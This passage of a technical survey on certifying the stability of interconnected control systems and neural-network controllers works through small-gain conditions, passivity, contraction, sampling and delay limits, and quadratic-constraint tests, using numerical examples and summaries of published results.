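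The loss tends to grow with the number of modules. Dashkovskiy and colleagues' 2009 paper treats each neuron of a recurrent network as a module, with gains proportional to the absolute values of the trained weights. For the network x⁺ = tanh(Wx), this approach gives Γ = |W|, the matrix of absolute values. Suppose W has 100 neurons and random weights with mean zero and standard deviation s/10. The spectral radius of W is about s, so the network is stable near rest for s below about 1. The spectral radius of |W| is about 8s, so the small-gain test requires s below about 0.125. The test is stricter because it adds the magnitudes of incoming signals that mostly cancel in the network.

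A module that is unstable alone also fails the test, because the spectral radius of a nonnegative matrix is at least as large as any entry on its diagonal. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + y with the controller y⁺ = −0.4x forms a stable loop, but its gain matrix has 1.2 on the diagonal, so the designer has to treat the plant and controller as one module. Grouping can also certify a loop like the one in the last row of the table. For the pair with a = 0.6 and b = −0.6, V = √(x² + y²) is multiplied by 0.78 at every step, so the pair can enter a larger network as a single module with that decay rate.

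A loop can also satisfy the small-gain condition with so little margin that the proof has no practical value. Suppose both connections have strength c and a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on each module. The certified bound on each module is then 0.1/(0.5 − c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0.5 from below.

| c | Certified decay rate | Certified bound | True worst case if the connections oppose |
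|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.49 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 0.499 | 0.999 | 100 | 0.40 |

When the connections reinforce each other, a constant push reaches the certified bound, so the loop is as sensitive as the bound implies, but when they oppose each other, the deviation never exceeds about 0.4 in any of these loops. The designer cannot tell from Γ which case applies, so at a spectral radius of 0.999 the designer needs either weaker connections or a better analysis.

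The condition can also guide design choices. Bullo and colleagues describe its use for controllers that compute each command with a few iterations of an optimisation algorithm, where it helps choose the sampling time and the number of iterations. For example, suppose that such a controller should send u = −0.7x to the toy plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u. It starts from its previous command, and each iteration removes a fifth of the remaining error e. If p = 0.8^k is the share of the error left after k iterations, the loop obeys

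x⁺ = 0.5x + e,  e⁺ = p(1.7e − 0.35x).

The small-gain condition requires 0.35p < 0.5(1 − 1.7p), or p < 0.417, which takes four iterations. The eigenvalues show that the loop is already stable with one iteration, though its deviation then shrinks by only 2% per step. Three extra iterations add little computation, and the proof then needs only bounds on the two modules. Going from four iterations to six lowers the certified rate from 0.99 to 0.78.

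### Several loops at once

Checking each loop separately is not enough in a larger network. Take three modules that each halve their state and receive 0.3 of each of the other two:

x_i⁺ = 0.5x_i + 0.3(x_j + x_k).

Each link has a gain of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The gain is 0.36 around any pair of modules and 0.216 around all three, so every loop gain is well below 1. But each row of Γ sums to 1.1, so if the three states start equal, they grow by 10% a step. Checking each loop separately misses this growth because the signals returning through several loops add up, which the spectral radius of Γ takes into account.

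If each module instead responds only to the largest of its inputs, so that V_i⁺ ≤ max_j γ_ijV_j, the separate checks are enough. Dashkovskiy and colleagues (2009) note that in this "max" form the small-gain condition is equivalent to a gain below 1 around every cycle. Few physical modules behave this way, but an engineer can replace a sum with a maximum by accepting a looser bound. For example, the sum of two nonnegative terms is at most twice the larger one.

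A spectral radius below 1 also does not guarantee that behaviour stays acceptable as the network grows. The chain from the previous section with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.11 has a spectral radius of 0.9 at any length, but each link amplifies a lasting disturbance by a factor of 1.1. A rate below 1 requires each weight to be more than 1.1 times the one before it, so across 100 links the weights differ by a factor of more than 13,000, and the overshoot constant grows by the same factor.

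Kawan, Mironchenko and colleagues (2019), in *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks*, avoid this problem by studying networks with infinitely many modules, which can stand in for large networks of unknown size. They prove that, in continuous time, such a network is exponentially ISS if the spectral radius of its gain operator, the infinite counterpart of Γ, is below 1, and they show that this condition cannot be relaxed under their assumptions. For an infinite version of the chain above, the spectral radius is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, so the infinite test correctly rejects a chain that passes the finite test at every length. An earlier theorem for infinite networks required every gain to be below 1, which the survey *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) calls "very conservative".

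### Contracting modules

If the modules are contracting, the designer does not need to know their equilibria in the connected network. The gap d_i between two trajectories of module i takes the place of V_i. If the gaps satisfy d_i⁺ ≤ γ_i1d_1 + … + γ_iNd_N, the same proof shows that the whole network contracts when the spectral radius of Γ is below 1.

Davydov and colleagues prove the continuous-time version. Module i contracts at rate c_i when its neighbours' states are held fixed, and its rate of change has Lipschitz constant γ_ij with respect to the state of module j. The gain matrix now has the negative rates on its diagonal:

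Γ = [−c₁, γ₁₂; γ₂₁, −c₂]

for two modules, and likewise for more. The whole network contracts if this matrix is Hurwitz, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. For two modules, the condition is γ₁₂γ₂₁ < c₁c₂. With c₁ = c₂ = 0.5, γ₁₂ = 0.8 and γ₂₁ = 0.2, the eigenvalues are −0.1 and −0.9, and gaps shrink like e^(−0.1t).

The proof uses a weighted sum of squares, ξ₁d₁² + … + ξ_Nd_N², to measure the gap in the whole network. Davydov and colleagues show that if every module affects every other through some path, suitable weights achieve exactly the rate given by the eigenvalue closest to zero. Otherwise, suitable weights can come as close to that rate as desired. They also show that the network is incrementally ISS, with a gain inversely proportional to this rate.

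This theorem allows any links with a finite Lipschitz constant, whereas the construction by Kozachkov and colleagues needs linear feedback links. But because the theorem uses only the sizes of the links, they have to be weak enough.

### Nonlinear gains and the loss of exponential decay

When the modules' ISS gains are nonlinear functions, a trip around the loop applies one function after the other. The natural condition for two modules is

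γ₁₂(γ₂₁(s)) < s  for every s > 0.

Surprisingly, this is not always enough. A counterexample in the 2005 paper by Dashkovskiy and colleagues, slightly changed here to cover negative states, is

ẋ = −x + y(1 − e^(−|y|)) + w,  ẏ = −y + x(1 − e^(−|x|)) + w.

Each module has the gain function s(1 − e^(−s)), which is always smaller than s. But a constant disturbance w = se^(−s) holds both states at s. For s = 10, w is about 0.00045, and for s = 20 it is about 0.00000004. A smaller disturbance can therefore sustain a larger deviation, which violates any ISS bound. The loop fails because the loss on each trip around it shrinks toward zero as the signal grows.

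Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly ruled out such cases in 1994 by requiring a margin. In their theorem, a trip around the loop must shrink every signal even when each module adds an extra α(s) to a signal of size s, where α grows without limit. Dashkovskiy and colleagues' 2005 theorem extends the condition to networks of any finite size. For linear gains, the condition is that the gain matrix has a spectral radius below 1, which always leaves a small margin. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) extends the theory to infinite networks.

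Other versions of the two-module theorem need no margin. According to the 2009 paper, the difference depends on how a module's bound combines the disturbance with the returning signal. If the bound adds them, even a tiny disturbance can offset a tiny loss, so a margin is needed. If the bound uses the larger of the two, a small disturbance adds nothing to a large returning signal, and the plain condition is enough.

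The 2009 paper also constructs a Lyapunov function for the whole. With nonlinear gains, fixed weights may not work, so each weight ξ_i becomes a function σ_i(r), the allowed size of V_i when the whole has size r. The whole then has the Lyapunov function

V = max_i σ_i⁻¹(V_i).

For two modules with σ₁(r) = r, the function σ₂ must lie between γ₂₁ and the inverse of γ₁₂. Suppose γ₂₁(s) = s² and γ₁₂(s) = 0.5√s, so that a trip around the loop from module 1 halves every signal. Then σ₂(r) must lie between r² and 4r². No fixed multiple of r stays in that range for all r, but σ₂(r) = 2r² does, which gives V = max(V₁, √(V₂/2)). Gains like these arise when one certificate measures distance and the other squared distance. Replacing V₂ with √V₂ makes both gains linear, so it helps to put all certificates in the same units before concluding that a loop is truly nonlinear.

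Exponential decay survives when every module has an exponential ISS Lyapunov function, all gains are linear and the spectral radius is below 1. With nonlinear gains, exponentially stable modules can form a stable loop that has no exponential rate. For example, let

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5y/√(1 + y²),  y⁺ = 0.5y + 0.5x/√(1 + x²).

Alone, each module halves its state at every step, so it takes four steps to get from 1 to below 0.1. In the loop, with both states starting at 1, this takes about 200 steps. A constant push of 0.001 on both modules moves their states by 0.16, compared with 0.002 for a module alone. Each trip around the loop shrinks the signal, but by a fraction that approaches zero as the states approach rest. The smallest linear gains that bound these modules' responses give a spectral radius of exactly 1, so the linear test correctly does not certify an exponential rate.

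### Assumptions and guarantees

The disturbance bounds for the worked example can be stated as two conditional guarantees. Module 1 keeps V₁ within 1.44 as long as V₂ stays within 0.78, and module 2 keeps V₂ within 0.78 as long as V₁ stays within 1.44. The guarantees depend on each other, but the reasoning is not circular because each guarantee about the next step relies only on the present step. If both bounds hold at the start, they hold at step 1, therefore at step 2, and so on.

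Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and use it to verify software and hardware made of many parts. Each component states an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its output that holds under that assumption. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, bring Lyapunov functions into this scheme. In place of yes-or-no statements they use numbers. The guarantee of a module is that its Lyapunov function is at least as large as some measure of its output. The assumption is a limit α on how fast the inputs can raise that function. In continuous time and for linear gains, a certified module satisfies

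V̇ ≤ −V + κV + α(input).

Capucci and Myers call κ the slack. It is the share of the decay already used up, so the module's decay rate is 1 − κ.

Their main addition is a certificate for the wiring, the description of which output feeds which input. The wiring passes if the modules' guarantees and the assumption about outside inputs together imply each module's own assumption. Signals that return through a loop use up further slack. Connecting the modules adds their slacks, and the whole system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if the total leaves some decay.

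In the continuous-time example, each module decays at rate 0.5 and so starts with a slack of 0.5. Take V₁ + 2V₂ as the function for the whole. The returning signals raise it at a rate of at most

0.8V₂ + 2·0.2V₁ = 0.4(V₁ + 2V₂),

so the wiring needs a slack of 0.4. The total is 0.9, which leaves a decay rate of 0.1, the same as from the eigenvalues. With the unweighted sum V₁ + V₂, the wiring would need 0.8, and the total of 1.3 would fail.

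The small-gain theorem can already prove the stability of any loop this account handles, using the same functions, and the designer still has to find those functions and their weights. Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work. The benefit is in the bookkeeping, since a certified combination is itself a certified module. The method therefore applies at every level of a hierarchy, and the slack tracks how much decay each level has used. The same rules cover yes-or-no safety properties of digital machines and some random processes. Another rule transfers a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one if every trajectory of the detailed model maps onto a trajectory of the simple one.

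### What an engineer can change

The stability proof for the whole loop uses only Γ, ψ and the bounds that relate each V_i to distance. It therefore still holds after a controller is retrained if the new controller satisfies the old one's inequality with the same or smaller coefficients.

The new controller usually comes with a new Lyapunov function, which also appears in the other modules' inequalities, so those inequalities must still hold with the new function. For example, a neighbour's bound might be that its own V rises by at most 0.2V₁, which relies on V₁ being at least as large as the controller's output. If the new V₁ can be small while the output is large, this bound is no longer valid, even though the controller's own row of Γ is unchanged. The guarantee in Capucci and Myers's scheme explicitly includes this requirement.

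The new module does not have to keep every entry of its row. For fixed weights and a target rate ρ, module i only needs to satisfy

γ_i1ξ_1 + … + γ_iNξ_N ≤ ρξ_i.

A module can satisfy this bound with different combinations of gains. In the worked example with ξ = (2, 1) and ρ = 0.9, module 1 has to keep 2γ₁₁ + γ₁₂ at or below 1.8. The old controller had γ₁₁ = 0.5 and γ₁₂ = 0.8. A new one with γ₁₁ = 0.3 and γ₁₂ = 1.2 decays faster alone and reacts more strongly to its neighbour, but still satisfies the bound.

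Frequent updates need care because the same state may have a higher value under the new Lyapunov function than under the old one. If both functions satisfy the same bounds c₁|x_i| ≤ V_i ≤ c₂|x_i|, the value can jump by a factor of at most c₂/c₁ at each swap. If c₂/c₁ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the decay offsets one jump in 6.6 steps, so the loop remains exponentially stable when swaps are at least seven steps apart. A controller that changes at every step would need one Lyapunov function that works for all its versions.

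Adding a module or a connection changes Γ and requires recomputing the weights, but each module's proof remains valid as long as its inequality still holds. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) similarly separates the modules' gain bounds from the network-level check for networks of neural controllers. It multiplies each module's gain inequality by a nonnegative weight, adds the results and checks a single matrix inequality for the whole network. That inequality contains the gain bounds, the weights and the connections between modules, but not the neural networks. If the matrix inequality holds, the combined controller has the overall gain that the robust stability proof requires.

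## Using the direction of the coupling: negative feedback, passivity and quadratic constraints

The small-gain condition ignores whether a connection opposes a deviation or reinforces it. Consider, in continuous time,

ẋ = −x + ay,  ẏ = −y − ax.

A deviation in x passes to y and comes back with the opposite sign. Take V = x² + y². Then

V̇ = 2x(−x + ay) + 2y(−y − ax) = −2V.

The terms containing the coupling coefficient a cancel, so the distance from rest shrinks like e^(−t) however strong the coupling is. The small-gain test establishes stability only when |a| is below 1.

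Large networks can benefit even more. Suppose 100 such modules all affect one another with strength 0.1, and the two connections between each pair have opposite signs. The same cancellation gives decay like e^(−t). But the matrix of connection sizes has a spectral radius of 9.9, so the network would pass the small-gain test only if its connections were about ten times weaker.

### Passivity

Passivity is the general property behind this cancellation. Let a module have input u and output v. It is passive if it has a storage function V, zero at rest and never negative, with

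V̇ ≤ uv.

For signals with several components, uv means the sum of the products of corresponding components. In an electrical circuit, u could be a voltage and v a current, and the inequality then means that stored energy grows at a rate no greater than the power supplied. The module ẋ = −x + u with output x is passive, because V = x²/2 gives V̇ = −x² + ux.

In a negative feedback connection, one module's output enters the other with a minus sign:

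u₁ = w₁ − v₂,  u₂ = w₂ + v₁.

Adding the two passivity inequalities gives

V̇₁ + V̇₂ ≤ (w₁ − v₂)v₁ + (w₂ + v₁)v₂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂.

The products v₁v₂ cancel, so the whole loop is passive with storage V₁ + V₂ and can serve as one passive module in a larger loop.

Passivity alone does not make anything decay. The pair ẋ = y, ẏ = −x consists of two passive modules in negative feedback, and it oscillates forever. For exponential decay it is enough that each storage function lies between two multiples of squared distance and that each module also loses storage in proportion to what it holds:

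V̇_i ≤ −cV_i + u_iv_i.

Without disturbances, the total then falls like e^(−ct). Losses in one module can also be enough for exponential decay, but the total storage may not prove it. In the loop ẋ = −x + y, ẏ = −x, only the first module has losses, and x² + y² momentarily stops falling whenever x = 0. The function V = x² − xy + y² satisfies V̇ = −V, so the loop decays exponentially, but finding this V required looking at both modules together.

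Jan Willems generalised passivity to dissipativity in 1972. A module is dissipative if V̇ ≤ s(u, v) for a chosen function s, called the supply rate. Passivity is the case s = uv. A limit g on the module's gain corresponds to s = g²u² − v².

Whether a module is passive can depend on which output the designer picks. A mass pushed by a force is passive if the output is its velocity but not if the output is its position. Small-gain tests apply to any module with a finite gain, including many that are not passive.

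### Recurrent networks with cancelling links

Kozachkov and colleagues turned this cancellation into a rule for connecting recurrent neural networks. Each network contracts in a weighted distance of its own, given by a matrix M_i called its metric. Linear links add L_ij x_j to the equation of network i. The rule is

L_ij = B_ij − M_i⁻¹B_jiᵀM_j,

where the designer may choose the matrices B_ij freely. With any such choice the whole assembly contracts, at least as fast as its slowest network.

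The proof follows the squared gap between two trajectories, summed over the networks with each measured in its own metric. Let δ_i be the gap in network i. The links between networks i and j contribute

δ_iᵀM_iL_ijδ_j + δ_jᵀM_jL_jiδ_i

to half its rate of change. The rule makes M_iL_ij equal to −L_jiᵀM_j, so these two terms add up to zero, and what remains is the contraction of the separate networks. For two single-state networks with M₁ = M₂ = 1, the rule gives links of a and −a, as in the opening example. With M₂ = 4 they are a and −a/4.

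Because B_ij is unconstrained, ordinary gradient training can adjust the links without leaving the stable set. A designer can also replace one network without changing the links, provided that the new network contracts in the old metric. If the metric changes, the links must change too.

Kozachkov and colleagues tested whether such a constrained assembly could still learn. Each assembly received an image one pixel at a time and classified it after the last pixel. The best one had 16 networks of 32 neurons each. The weights inside each network were random and mostly zero, and training changed only the links between networks and the input and output layers. On handwritten digits with the pixels in scrambled order, mean accuracy was 96.85% over four runs. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 64.72% over ten runs. The best runs reached 96.94% and 65.72%, above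 the previous records of 96.3% and 64.2% for provably stable recurrent networks. S4, an unconstrained model with about 60 times as many parameters, had reached 91.13% on CIFAR10.

As a control, they removed the constraint from the links of a 24-network assembly, and accuracy on the scrambled digits fell from 96.7% to 47.0%. The constraint helped training in this setup, though the unconstrained version might have done better with a different training procedure. The experiments show that the networks can still learn under the constraint. None of the tasks involves a plant, so the evidence for stability comes from the proof.

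Kozachkov and colleagues list several limits. They consider only metrics that stay constant, which may exclude some stable networks. The extra matrices slow down training, and nobody had tested the method at the scale of large modern models. A pair with nonlinear links shows why the feedback links have to be linear:

ẋ = −x + aφ(y),  ẏ = −y − aφ(x).

The coupling now contributes a(φ′(y) − φ′(x))δ_xδ_y, which cancels only when the two slopes are equal. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, Euclidean distance can be used to prove contraction only when |a| < 2. When |a| ≥ 2 and the slopes can reach both 0 and 1, this is the two-neuron network mentioned earlier, for which no other constant metric works either. Stability of the resting state is easier to preserve. For φ = tanh, each module is passive with output tanh(x) and storage ln cosh(x), and the coupling terms cancel for every a.

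### Sampling and delay

The cancellation relies on each module responding to the other's present state. A digital computer has to advance in steps, and the simplest method, an Euler step of length h, gives

x⁺ = x + h(−x + ay),  y⁺ = y + h(−y − ax).

One step multiplies x² + y² by (1 − h)² + h²a². The loop is therefore stable exactly when

a² < (2 − h)/h.

|a| must be below about 4.36 at h = 0.1, 1.73 at h = 0.5, and 1 at h = 1. The coupling turns the state around the origin, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. The small-gain test requires |a| < 1 for every h up to 1, so using the direction of the coupling gives no advantage over that test at h = 1.

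Bullo, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2021), in *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces*, prove a general version of this limit. If a system contracts at rate c in a weighted Euclidean distance and its rate of change has Lipschitz constant ℓ, one Euler step of size h multiplies the squared gap by at most 1 − 2hc + h²ℓ², so the step is still a contraction if h is below 2c/ℓ². In the example, c = 1 and ℓ² = 1 + a², which gives exactly the limit above. *A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows* (2021) gives a similar bound for systems whose equations change over time.

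The same problem arises with passivity, which in discrete time requires V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ uv, where uv is the product of the module's input and output. If the module's output is its state and the state is zero, the right side is zero for every input, but an input that moves the state away from zero increases V. Such a module cannot be passive, even though its continuous-time counterpart is.

Physical modules often run continuously but exchange messages only at intervals. If each module in the example receives the other's state every T time units and holds that value in between, the Euler formula applies with h = 1 − e^(−T). If messages instead flow continuously but arrive late by τ, the loop with |a| > 1 is stable only for

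τ < arcsin(1/|a|)/√(a² − 1).

| Coupling \|a\| | Longest Euler step | Longest interval between messages | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Strong coupling makes the loop oscillate quickly, so a late correction can push in the direction of the deviation instead of against it. A designer who relies on opposing signs therefore also needs a bound on the delay. The loop with |a| = 0.9, however, tolerates any delay because a delay does not change the size of a signal. A later section covers certificates for delayed networks.

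In *Sampled-data Systems*, Chen, Bullo and Dall'Anese (2025) study a continuous plant whose controller measures the state every T time units, runs n iterations of an algorithm and holds the resulting command until the next measurement. They prove one result based on gains and another based on the behaviour of the closed loop.

For the gain-based result, suppose the plant contracts at rate c when the command is fixed, and each iteration shrinks the algorithm's remaining error by a factor q below 1. Let b bound the effect of the command on the plant, and k the effect of the measured state on one iteration. If

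bk < c(1 − q),

the loop is exponentially stable for every T and every n. Like other small-gain tests, it excludes plants that are unstable without control.

The other result covers such plants. It starts from an idealised loop in which the algorithm finishes instantly and the command is always current. If this loop contracts, then for every n, including n = 1, there is a positive T(n) such that the real loop is exponentially stable for all sampling intervals shorter than T(n). The result accounts for the direction of the coupling because the idealised loop includes the controller's actual response.

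The guaranteed limit on the sampling interval T can be well below the true one. For the unstable plant ẋ = x + u with the ideal command u = −2x, applying the command at each sample multiplies the state by 2 − e^T from one sample to the next, so the loop is stable for T below ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The formula in Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees stability only up to 0.15. If the controller instead makes one iteration per sample, z⁺ = −x + 0.5z, the true limit is 0.69 and the guaranteed one is 0.07. Plants with faster instabilities need faster sampling, so no single sampling interval is safe for all plants.

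Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to model predictive control, in which the controller optimises a short predicted future and sends the first command of the plan. They claim the first rigorous proof that a single iteration per sample can be enough. In simulations of a mass pushed along a line, one gradient step per sample kept the loop stable at a sampling interval of T = 0.1, but the loop became unstable when the interval was made large enough. In a version that penalised high speeds and distant positions, the idealised loop contracted only in part of the state space, so the theorem also requires trajectories to stay in that part. Chen and colleagues checked this with T = 0.02 by simulating trajectories that started on the edge of a smaller region. The simulations are good evidence that the condition holds in this example, but they don't prove it.

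### Quadratic constraints as a common language

Gain bounds, passivity and slope bounds can each be written as a quadratic inequality in the input p and output q, so one test can use them together.

| Fact about the module | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Gain at most g | g²p² − q² ≥ 0 |
| Passive | pq ≥ 0 |
| Slope between 0 and 1 | δq(δp − δq) ≥ 0 |

In the last row, δp is the difference between two inputs and δq is the difference between the corresponding outputs. Tanh and ReLU both satisfy the inequality in that row. For a module with memory, the inequality may fail at some moments and hold only when summed or integrated over time, often after filtering the signals. It is then called an integral quadratic constraint (IQC).

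To see how a proof uses such a constraint, take x⁺ = 0.9x − φ(x), where φ has slopes between 0 and 1. Let δ be the gap between two states and q the gap between the values of φ. The next squared gap is

(0.9δ − q)² = 0.81δ² − 1.8q(δ − q) − 0.8q².

The slope constraint makes q(δ − q) nonnegative, so the gap shrinks to at most 0.9 of its size in each step. With only the gain bound |q| ≤ |δ|, q could equal −δ, and the gap could grow by a factor of 1.9. The slope constraint rules this out because it requires φ to rise with its input, so subtracting φ opposes the gap.

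In larger systems, a computer finds the multiplier (1.8 here) and the quadratic Lyapunov function together by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices whose eigenvalues must all have the right sign. For a neural network, the sharpest version uses a slope constraint for every neuron, so its matrices grow with the network. In *Advances in Contraction Theory*, Bullo and colleagues put the practical limit of the related test for Lipschitz constants at a few thousand neurons.

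### Large neural networks in a loop

Researchers long had to choose between this detailed test and a gain-only test that replaces the network by its Lipschitz constant. In September 2026, Wang, Seiler and colleagues proposed an intermediate test in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. It applies to a linear plant in feedback with a feedforward network, plus uncertain parts described by IQCs.

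Their method splits the large matrix condition into one condition on the plant and another on the network. Three unknown matrices link the two conditions. Y₁ weights the network's input, Y₂ its output, and Y₃ the products of input and output. The gain-only test is the special case in which Y₁ and Y₂ are multiples of the identity and Y₃ is zero. With a nonzero Y₃, the test can use the direction of the network's response as well as its size.

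The method first works through the network layer by layer with an existing algorithm for bounding Lipschitz constants. This leaves a matrix condition whose size depends on the plant and the last two layers but not on the network's depth. The method then improves the three matrices in turn, for up to ten rounds. If it still finds no proof, it returns "unknown", which does not mean the loop is unstable.

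Wang and colleagues compared the tests by the incremental gain each could certify. This gain bounds how much the outputs of two trajectories differ, relative to the difference between their disturbances, with both differences squared and summed over time. Smaller values are better. The first two plants were synthetic, with networks of 50 neurons per layer. The third was a spacecraft docking problem in which a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adjusted the commands of a conventional controller, and each thruster's strength could be off by 5%.

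| Loop | Every neuron | New test | Best gain-only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One-state plant, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five-state plant, 100 layers | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
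| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the test with a constraint for every neuron worked at 60 layers, or 3,000 neurons, and failed at 80 layers. The new test handled 250,000 neurons. In the docking problem, the new test's bound was 7% above that of the most detailed test, while the best gain-only bound was 56% above it.

Run time and memory use depend mostly on the algorithm that processes the layers. At 5,000 layers, the algorithm that had given the tightest bounds ran out of memory and another took more than an hour, so the results in the table come from faster, cruder algorithms. For networks of 20 to 120 layers with 20 neurons each, Wang and colleagues report run times comparable to those of gain-only tests. These times cover a single check at the final gain value but not the search for that value, which takes many checks.

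Every loop in the table also passed a gain-only test, so the experiments show that the extra information tightens the bounds, but they include no loop that only the new test could certify. The new test guarantees that trajectories approach one another. Unlike the guarantees in earlier sections, this one gives no decay rate, and its gain limits the total squared deviation instead of the peak. Wang and colleagues construct a time-varying loop that passes the most detailed test although its trajectories never settle at a fixed point.

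A gain-only test is still the sensible first check, because it needs little information about each module and its result often still holds under delays and slow sampling. If the test fails, or its disturbance bound is too large to be useful, using the signs of the connections may be enough to prove stability, but the designer then has to guarantee those signs and the timing of the signals in the real machine.

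## How to certify a single neural network module

The small-gain condition uses two numbers from each module, one for how fast its state settles and one for how strongly it responds to its inputs. Ordinary training does not limit either number. An engineer can obtain them by testing the trained weights with a matrix inequality, or by using an architecture that satisfies a chosen bound for any weights. A third option is to train a Lyapunov function alongside the network and then prove that the function decreases throughout a region of states.

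### A condition on the weights

D'Amico and colleagues study recurrent networks of the form

x⁺ = f(Ax + Bu),

where f applies an activation function to each neuron separately. Some neurons may be linear, so the same form also describes linear plants and integrators. Let Ã and B̃ be the matrices A and B with each row multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of that neuron's activation, which is 1 for tanh, ReLU and linear neurons. The network is incrementally ISS if some positive definite matrix P satisfies

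ÃᵀPÃ − P ≺ 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left has only negative eigenvalues. P must also have a zero in every off-diagonal position in the row and column of each nonlinear neuron.

The proof measures the gap between two trajectories in the weighted distance that P defines. If the network were linear, the inequality would directly imply that this gap shrinks at every step. An activation function then shrinks each neuron's gap further or leaves it unchanged, but the factor differs between neurons. When P has nonzero off-diagonal entries, this uneven shrinking can lengthen the overall gap. With P = [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1], for example, the gap (1, 1) has squared length 0.2. If the second neuron is a ReLU in its flat region, the gap becomes (1, 0), with squared length 1. The zero pattern prevents this, so the activations never lengthen the gap.

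The same argument gives the numbers for composition. Let ρ be the smallest number for which ÃᵀPÃ ≤ ρP, and let d be the gap in the weighted distance. For an input difference δu,

d⁺ ≤ √ρ·d + |B̃δu|_P,

where |·|_P is length in that distance. The decay rate is therefore √ρ, and the gain is the size of B̃ divided by 1 − √ρ.

One of their examples has two neurons with

A = [0.4178, −0.8544; 0.8199, 0.3573]

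and P = diag(1.2122, 1.2657). The largest eigenvalue of ÃᵀPÃ − P is −0.1135, so the network passes. Its proven decay rate is about 0.95. If an input enters the first neuron with weight 1, the proven gain is about 21, which allows for inputs that keep pushing in time with the network's rotation. A constant input of 1 would move the state by only about 0.97 if both neurons were linear. An older condition uses the absolute values of the weights, like the small-gain test with one module per neuron, and rejects this network because the spectral radius of |A| is 1.225. The new condition succeeds because the two neurons push each other in opposite directions. D'Amico and colleagues prove that it accepts every network that any of three earlier conditions accepts, within the classes they compare.

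A plant and a controller of this form, connected in feedback, make a larger network of the same form. If the plant has matrices A_s, B_s and C_s, and the controller has A_c, B_c, C_c and D_c, the matrix of the loop is

A = [A_c, −B_cC_s; B_sC_c, A_s − B_sD_cC_s].

The engineer can therefore apply the test to the whole loop, even if the plant is unstable on its own. The loop's own matrix still has to pass, because belonging to the class does not guarantee stability. A series connection passes if each of its parts does.

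The condition is global, so a loop that is stable only near rest cannot satisfy it. For example, suppose a controller with a tanh output steers the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x + y through y⁺ = tanh(−0.4x). This loop is stable near rest, but the command's magnitude never exceeds 1, so the state grows without bound from large enough starting values. No suitable P therefore exists.

D'Amico and colleagues also use the inequality to design controllers. The unknown controller gain J multiplies the unknown P, which makes the problem nonlinear. In several architectures, replacing the product JP with a new unknown H makes it linear. A standard solver then finds H and P, which give J = HP⁻¹. They tried this on a simulated process that neutralises acid by adjusting a flow of alkali. From 70,000 measurements they fitted a model with five linear and three tanh neurons, which scored 84% on a fit index where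 100% is perfect. The controller had five tanh neurons and an integrator, which accumulates the tracking error so that no constant error can persist. The solver found a certificate for the loop, and the output converged to its target from 20 random starts.

The same controller also worked on a physics-based simulator of the process, with an observer estimating the model's state. The proof applies only to the fitted model with a measured state, so it does not cover this test.

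If every path to the plant's output passes through a tanh, the output is bounded. When the target lies beyond that bound, the error never reaches zero, so an integrator in the loop grows without limit. D'Amico and colleagues prove that no loop combining an integrator with such a plant can be incrementally ISS. In a small example, the solver found a controller when one of the plant's two neurons was linear and reported failure when both were tanh.

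### Networks with a prescribed gain

Testing the weights after training may end in failure, and enforcing the condition during training means solving a constrained problem. Some architectures avoid both by passing freely chosen numbers through formulas that always produce a stable network. Take a linear module h⁺ = λh + bu with output h. For any real numbers m and q, let

λ = exp(−e^m)  and  b = γ(1 − λ)tanh(q).

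Then λ lies between 0 and 1, and the module's gain is |b|/(1 − λ) = γ|tanh(q)|, which is below γ. The module therefore stays in the safe set whatever values gradient training gives m and q.

Recurrent equilibrium networks, introduced by Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, apply this idea to nonlinear recurrent networks. For any matrix X and any positive ε, the matrix XᵀX + εI is positive definite. The construction takes the network's weights from blocks of this matrix so that its positive definiteness is the stability inequality. The resulting networks can be contracting and have a prescribed gain. However, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) note in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* that each step generally requires solving an equation for the neurons' values, and that the computer has to process a sequence one step at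 a time.

Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, build a network from layers that each contain a linear recurrent system followed by a nonlinear function without memory. They prescribe its L2 gain. This gain compares the root of the summed squares of the output with that of the input, over all time and starting from rest. The construction has three parts:

1. For each linear system, free parameters give a matrix A and the remaining matrices, scaled so that the system's gain is at most γ_i.
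2. The nonlinear function in layer i has a Lipschitz constant of at most ζ_i. Each layer adds its input to its output, so its gain is at most 1 + γ_iζ_i.
3. The product of these layer gains, multiplied by the sizes of the input and output matrices, bounds the whole network. The formula divides the output matrix by whatever factor brings this bound down to the prescribed value.

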